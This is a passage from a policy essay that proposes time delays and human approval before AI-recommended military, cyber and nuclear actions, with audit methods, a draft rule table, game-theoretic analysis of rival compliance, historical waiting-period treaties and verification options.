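Officials may also label offensive actions as defensive. Obama's cyber directive distinguished the two by purpose, so the same intrusion into a foreign server could count as either. A delay rule should instead classify actions by where their effects occur. Auditors could then randomly sample "defensive" actions and count how many affected people, territory or networks outside the state. Kimball recommends independent audits of AI in nuclear operations, and the same auditors could check these samples.

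Reviewers may approve everything within seconds. In September 2026, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may be too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval times can reveal rushed reviews. If the evidence takes two minutes to read and half of all approvals arrive within ten seconds, many reviewers are not reading it. But reviewers who know they are being timed may leave the file open for two minutes, so auditors should also track how often reviewers reject a request or ask for more information.

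Incentives can make hasty approval more likely. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports on Gaza in which a source said automation had increased the output of Israel's targeting division from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. They also note that someone who wrongly overrules the machine is personally responsible, while someone who accepts its bad advice can blame the machine. Commanders could counter this by giving reviewers credit for justified rejections.

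The best test is to plant false warnings and see how many the reviewers catch. The results also estimate r, the share of false warnings that a wait exposes. If reviewers catch 30 out of 40, r is about 0.75, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be from 0.6 to 0.86. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, since people who are rested and expecting a test will probably do better than a real night shift. A training tape running on live equipment caused the 1979 alarm, so the planted warnings must stay off the live system.

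An enemy may provoke alarms to exhaust the reviewers. Gallego warns that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing accidents, so that allies restrict American access to their bases. False alarms could serve a similar purpose at less risk. If 30 arrive in one night and each takes 20 minutes to check, they take ten hours of work. Commanders should record the number of alarms per shift, and whether reviewers approve faster or catch fewer planted warnings as the shift goes on. Grouping alarms that have the same cause reduces the work. Making the system less sensitive would also reduce it, but an enemy preparing a real attack might want that.

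All these measurements need staff and money. Liang notes that the Senate committee would give the Pentagon's operational testing office new duties for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Penalties can also encourage compliance. Companies that join Trump's August 2026 programme of cyber operations against foreign criminals must put up at least $1 million as security against breaking the programme's rules, according to The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad*.

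### A worked draft

The draft below is for a state with good missile defences and submarines that would survive a first strike. In every row the AI system may gather evidence and recommend an action, but it cannot carry out the action or pass on the order until the conditions are met. The times are starting points and should be tested in exercises.

| Action | Trigger | Length | Approver | Default | Waiver |
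|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a rocket | It is heading for people and is too fast or too small to be a crewed aircraft | None | Base commander, in advance | Fire | Not needed |
| Firing at a possible aircraft | The crew cannot rule out people on board | Until a second person has checked its altitude, speed and transponder, or until the last useful shot | Ship's captain or battery commander | Hold fire, except in a war zone closed to civilian flights | Regional air commander, for a named area and at most 24 hours |
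| Striking a missile launcher abroad | The target is on another state's territory | 30 minutes | Regional commander and a civilian official | Stay on hold and pass to deputies, then drop if the system loses track of the launcher | Regional commander may skip the wait, but not the civilian's consent, while missiles are getting through |
| Cyberattack on a foreign power grid | It could endanger lives or cause lasting damage abroad | Three days | Head of government, with the consent of the defence and foreign ministers | Drop | Head of government may cut the wait to six hours during open war |
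| Nuclear retaliation on warning | Sensors report incoming missiles, but none has exploded | Three hours | Head of government or successor | Proceed with an order already given if sensors confirm a nuclear explosion on home or allied territory, otherwise drop | None |
| Nuclear first use | Sensors have reported no enemy nuclear launch or explosion | At least 24 hours, and until the legislature has voted | Head of government and legislature | Drop | Two senior officials certify that an enemy is about to launch and that conventional weapons cannot stop it, with a wait of at least one hour |

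The rocket needs no delay because waiting could get people killed, while a mistake would waste an interceptor. The possible aircraft gets a check instead of a fixed wait because hundreds of passengers may be aboard, and the time available depends on how far away it is. If nobody answers, the launcher strike stays on hold because the launcher may fire again. It needs a civilian's consent because hitting another state's territory could widen the war. The request to attack the power grid lapses because the state loses little by asking again, and investigators may learn more about who was responsible. Nuclear retaliation goes ahead after a confirmed explosion so that an enemy gains nothing by killing the leader. Without a confirmed explosion, it lapses because the warning was probably false. First use lapses because an unanswered request should never start a nuclear war.

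The row on nuclear retaliation is the most open to dispute. Without a waiver, the state gives up launching before the first warheads land and accepts that it may lose many of its silo missiles. A government unwilling to accept that could allow an immediate launch once satellites and radar had both confirmed a massive attack. It would still be exposed to a repeat of 1979, when warning screens showed an attack that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected.

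## Whether rival states would keep the same delay

A state that adopts the draft rule above cannot make its rivals adopt it too. They may follow the same rule, claim to follow it, or make plans that assume their opponent will wait. How much this matters depends mainly on what a state would lose by waiting when its rival does not.

### When a state can wait alone

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, each decide whether to delay any nuclear launch for a few hours. A state that doesn't wait may start a war over a false alarm. That risk adds 10 units to each side's expected loss. If both arsenals would survive a first strike, waiting adds only 1 unit to a state's own expected loss, because it might lose some silo missiles.

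If the first mover can instead destroy the other side's weapons, a state that waits when its rival does not loses 30 units rather than 1, and the rival gains 15. The table shows A's total in each case. B's totals are the same with the roles reversed, and all the numbers are invented.

| Situation and A's choice | B delays | B does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| Forces survive: A delays | −1 | −11 |
| Forces survive: A does not delay | −10 | −20 |
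| First mover wins: A delays | −1 | −40 |
| First mover wins: A does not delay | +5 | −20 |

When forces survive, A is 9 units better off with the delay whatever B does, so it has reason to keep the delay without a treaty or inspectors. A is also 10 units better off if B waits, but A would only hurt itself by dropping its own delay in protest.

When the first mover wins, A and B each do better without the delay, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up at −20, when waiting would have left both at −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement can hold only if each state would notice the other dropping the delay in time to drop its own, because a cheater would then get −20 instead of +5. If d is the chance of noticing in time, cheating brings an average of 5 × (1 − d) − 20 × d, which is worse than the −1 from waiting once d is above 0.24. If the gain from striking first were 60 instead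 of 15, d would have to be above 0.73.

Trust matters more when striking first gains less. If the gain were only 6 units, a state that dropped the delay while its rival kept it would get −4, which is worse than the −1 it would get if both kept it. Each state would then want to keep the delay if its rival did and drop it if its rival dropped it, so a false rumour that one side had dropped the delay could lead both to abandon it.

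On 5 June 1967, Egypt's air force was in the position shown in the lower half of the table, and Israel destroyed most of it in a few hours, largely on the ground. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, define "crisis stability" as the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. This stability comes mainly from forces that can survive a strike. Su, Wan and colleagues warn that a state that fears for its retaliatory forces may adopt a launch-on-warning posture. AI could create that fear. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, expects software that continuously tracks submarines and mobile missiles to make states less confident that they could retaliate.

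Rivals can also have different forces. A state with submarines at sea can keep a delay on its own, but a rival with a few dozen missiles at known sites may believe that it cannot. The first state's delay doesn't protect those missiles, so the rival has little reason to copy it.

| Decision | What A risks if it waits and B does not | Can A wait alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Ships and people, as it would if B waited too | No, and an agreement would not help |
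| Two warships in range of each other | The ship | No |
| Cyber retaliation | Sometimes its way into B's network | Usually |
| Cyberattack on military networks as a war begins | Its own ability to give orders | Only with good backups |
| Nuclear launch, with submarines at sea | Some silo missiles | Yes |
| Nuclear launch, with a few missiles at known sites | The whole arsenal | Not safely |

States have little reason to negotiate about interception, because a ship that shoots down a missile quickly does not threaten anyone who hasn't fired one. Interceptors in orbit are an exception, since a rival might fear they could block its retaliation.

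A state that waits three days before a cyberattack can usually carry it out afterward, unless the attack relies on an unknown flaw in the rival's software that the rival happens to fix in the meantime. The five-second proposal already acknowledges that the slower of the two warships is at a disadvantage.

### Treaties that required states to wait

Governments have agreed to wait before going to war, usually for months. William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, negotiated treaties under which two countries would investigate a dispute before fighting over it. The first, with El Salvador, dates from 7 August 1913, according to his letter to the Senate, which his newspaper The Commoner printed. The Peace Economy Project, an American campaign group, says 29 more countries signed, including every European great power except Germany and Austria-Hungary.

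The UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (September 1914) sent any dispute that diplomacy could not settle to a standing commission of five. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one person from a third country, and the two governments agreed on a fifth who was a citizen of neither. Both governments promised not to declare war or begin hostilities before the commission reported, which it had to do within a year of declaring its investigation open. Once it had reported, either government could act as it chose.

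An angry government may find it humiliating to ask for an inquiry, so the treaty let the commission offer one if its members were unanimous. The treaty with El Salvador barred both countries from expanding their armed forces during the year's delay, but most later treaties left out this ban, so a country could use the time to arm.

No two signatories seem to have come close to war and then stopped for a commission. Germany accepted the idea but never signed. When a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915 and killed 128 Americans, Bryan wanted a similar inquiry, but President Wilson preferred a firmer line and Bryan resigned. Bryan's letter also mentions treaties with the Dominican Republic and Chile. American marines occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916 without any inquiry. Apparently the only case under these treaties came more than 70 years later, when a commission under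 the Chilean treaty set the compensation for a car bomb that Chilean agents had planted in Washington in 1976.

The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, required all its members to wait before going to war. Under Article 12 of its Covenant, they had to submit any dispute likely to cause a rupture to arbitrators, a court or the League's Council, then wait at least three months after the ruling or report. The Council had six months to report, so the wait could last nine months. The 42 founding members included Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Germany joined in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934, but the United States never did. Under Article 16, the other members were to cut off trade with any member that broke the rule.

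The League's best result came in October 1925, when Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a shooting on the border. The Council's president reminded both governments of Article 12, and the Council demanded a withdrawal. Greece complied within days and later paid compensation. But Greece was a small country, and the great powers all wanted the fighting to stop.

They were less united in the 1930s. In September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region. Japan never declared war and called its actions self-defence, so it could deny that Article 12 applied. The League's investigators took a year to report, and by then Japan had set up a puppet state. When the League's Assembly accepted the report in February 1933, Japan left the League.

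After Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Wal Wal in December 1934, Italy eventually agreed to arbitration but used the delay to ship an army to East Africa. The arbitrators blamed neither side on 3 September 1935, and Italy invaded on 3 October, two months before Article 12 of the League Covenant would have allowed it to. The League found that Italy had broken the article and imposed sanctions, but these excluded oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Italy captured Ethiopia's capital the following May.

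Everyone could see the Italian invasion, so inspectors would not have saved Article 12. In the table's terms, the chance of detection was close to 1, but Italy did not expect a penalty large enough to deter it. The victims could not respond effectively alone, and the states that could were unwilling to risk a war. A delay between two nuclear powers is different, since each can punish the other by dropping its own delay. A delay that many states promise each other would have the same enforcement problem as Article 12.

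The wording also mattered, because a rule against "war" let Japan attack without declaring one, much as later US presidents argued about the meaning of "hostilities". A modern agreement should name physical acts, such as firing a missile across a border. It should also restrict preparations, as sixteen states in the Americas did in a 1923 treaty that banned mobilisation during an inquiry. Paraguay signed the treaty but Bolivia did not, and the two fought from 1932 to 1935.

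### What nuclear states have promised

Nuclear-armed states have made many promises about human control over nuclear weapons in recent years. In November 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The US policy quoted earlier, that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions", comes from section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea. Several of the seven states included submitted statements in 2026 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

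| State | Statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, 2026 | A human in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A decisive role for human judgment, with oversight by the top leadership |
| China | White paper, 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, 2022, which its 2026 report cites | Human control of every action critical to nuclear decisions |
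| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| India | Statement in Geneva, 2026 | Nuclear decisions stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Submission to the UN | Support for human control, which it urges all nuclear states to endorse |

None of the passages that the Arms Control Association quotes mentions time. A president who approved a computer's recommendation two seconds after seeing it would satisfy all of them. The American and French promises are the broadest because they cover the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision, but neither requires anyone to spend any time checking that information.

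The Arms Control Association also finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting the principle into practice. In 2024, Russia objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" on the grounds that international law does not define them. A minimum wait avoids that objection because it can be specified in minutes. But it raises others, because a ten-minute wait may disadvantage Russia more than the United States, which has longer warning of an attack.

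### Calls for more decision time

Nobel laureates and other experts adopted the Rome Declaration of July 2026 after a three-day meeting at the Vatican. It urges states to "extend decision time" and move away from launching on warning. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The declaration doesn't define "reckless" or specify how many minutes to add, and it doesn't bind any government. The full text is in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

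The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) argues that rivals have a shared interest in preserving decision time. It recommends keeping missiles at lower readiness, testing crisis hotlines regularly, and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. States can start on these measures without a treaty. It also interprets the Biden–Xi statement to mean that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This is close to a delay rule, although a drafter would still have to specify how much time.

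A project called Firebreaks may produce more specific proposals. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page, the network is carrying out the project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Scholars will list policies for limiting the risks of AI in nuclear operations, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other countries' forces whether the policies would work in those countries. The last stage matters most for a shared delay, because a country with few submarines may reject a wait that suits a country with many.

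In July, Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposed keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority, a measure Sethi also supports. Command systems would also have automatic "tripwires" that block any step toward nuclear use until a person approves, but the tripwires would set no minimum time for that decision. He also wants nuclear states to report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI, which might at least reveal whether two rivals mean the same thing by human control.

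### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks take place under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes.

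The GGE on LAWS is unlikely to produce a delay without a new proposal. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, would have states limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, where it operates, and how many attacks it makes. States would also have to be able to deactivate it "in a timely manner". These provisions restrict a weapon after its launch but do not require a wait before it fires. The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

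The draft also applies only to weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a person's intervention. It would exclude cyberattacks, nearly all nuclear decisions, and any missile that an officer launches on an AI system's advice. States could still add a useful provision for the weapons it does cover, such as a minimum time for a person to review the planned area and targets before activation, though air defences would need an exception.

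### Checking that a rival really waits

A delay that exists only in software is very hard for another state to check. Suppose state A shows state B's inspectors the program that holds every strike order for six hours. The inspectors can read the code and watch it work, but A can replace it after they leave. Computers can produce a signed fingerprint of the software they are running, which would let B check remotely that the program had not changed. But this would cover only one machine, and A might have another machine, or a telephone line, that passes orders without waiting. A would also be reluctant to show B the code, because B could search it for flaws.

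The United States and Russia made a promise of this kind in January 1994, when Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check whether the other had complied, and crews could reload the old targets in minutes or less. The agreement may have improved relations, but it gave neither country extra time in a crisis.

A physical delay is easier to observe. If state A stores its warheads in a depot 50 km from its missiles, crews have to load them onto trucks, drive to the silos and lift them into place, which takes hours for one missile and probably weeks for hundreds. Inspectors can open a missile chosen at random and see that it carries no warhead, and satellite images may show the trucks. Under New START, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, and in some of these inspectors counted the warheads on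 a particular missile. They could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired.

B must be able to notice a change before A can benefit from it. If restoring the missiles takes two days and B's satellites pass over every few hours, B will probably notice in time, but if A can remove the delay in ten seconds, B's chance of noticing in time is close to zero, far below the 0.24 required in the example. Physical checks can also fail if A hides warheads, and a crisis could still set off the race to restore readiness described earlier.

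Storing warheads separately also doesn't suit every force. A submarine that left its warheads in port could not retaliate after a surprise attack. States could agree to keep submarines at a distance, as Andreasen suggests, but verifying this would reveal where the submarines are and make them easier to destroy. Kimball suggests freezing the number of missile launchers, which is easier to verify because states can count silos and submarines remotely, but a freeze would not slow down any launch.

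Cyber weapons are even harder to inspect, because a weapon may consist only of knowing about a security flaw. But a state can usually delay cyber retaliation without its rival's cooperation, so it doesn't need inspections.

A sealed mechanical time lock, like those on bank vaults, might be a useful compromise for some conventional missiles. It would block the launcher for a set time after someone starts the launch procedure, and inspectors could check the seal without seeing any software. Inspectors would still have to find all the launchers, and the owner could break the seals at the start of a war.

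### Whether a declared delay invites attack

Critics of declared restraint argue that it helps an aggressor. A publicly declared delay before any counterattack reveals how long the enemy has, and it may make a state look unwilling to fight at all. Lowther and Williams use similar reasoning to argue for keeping the option to launch on attack.

The opposing argument is that a delay by one state gives its rival less reason to hurry, provided the rival believes the state will keep to it. The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how two states that both preferred peace could still go to war, because each might strike first for fear that the other was about to.

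Both views have some historical support. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 older silo missiles due for retirement. On 5 October, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he was taking 503 land-based missiles off alert. Neither had waited for a treaty, and nobody exploited the change. But the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union dissolved that December, so the example is weak evidence of how rivals would act on the edge of war.

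Israel's experience in October 1973 gives less support to the case for restraint. On the morning of 6 October, Prime Minister Golda Meir knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but decided against striking first, partly to keep American support. They attacked that afternoon, and Israel lost many soldiers and aircraft in the first days. Meir's restraint did not cause the attack, since both countries had already decided on it, but it did put Israel at a military disadvantage. Israel could survive that disadvantage, and the United States later flew in large quantities of weapons.

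The argument that a public delay reassures rivals and the argument that it invites attack are often about different actions. A frightened rival most wants to know that no surprise attack is coming, so a public delay on first strikes reassures it. An aggressor gains little from that delay, because it does not slow the response to an attack. A public delay on retaliation is riskier. It reassures a rival that a false alarm will not start a war, but it also lets an aggressor know it would have time before the response. The size of that risk depends on whether the aggressor expects the other state's weapons and chain of command to survive the wait.

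A state could therefore publish all its rules for striking first, including how long it must wait and who must consent. It could keep the exact timing of retaliation secret, while saying that it does not need to hurry and showing that its submarines and chain of command would survive an attack.
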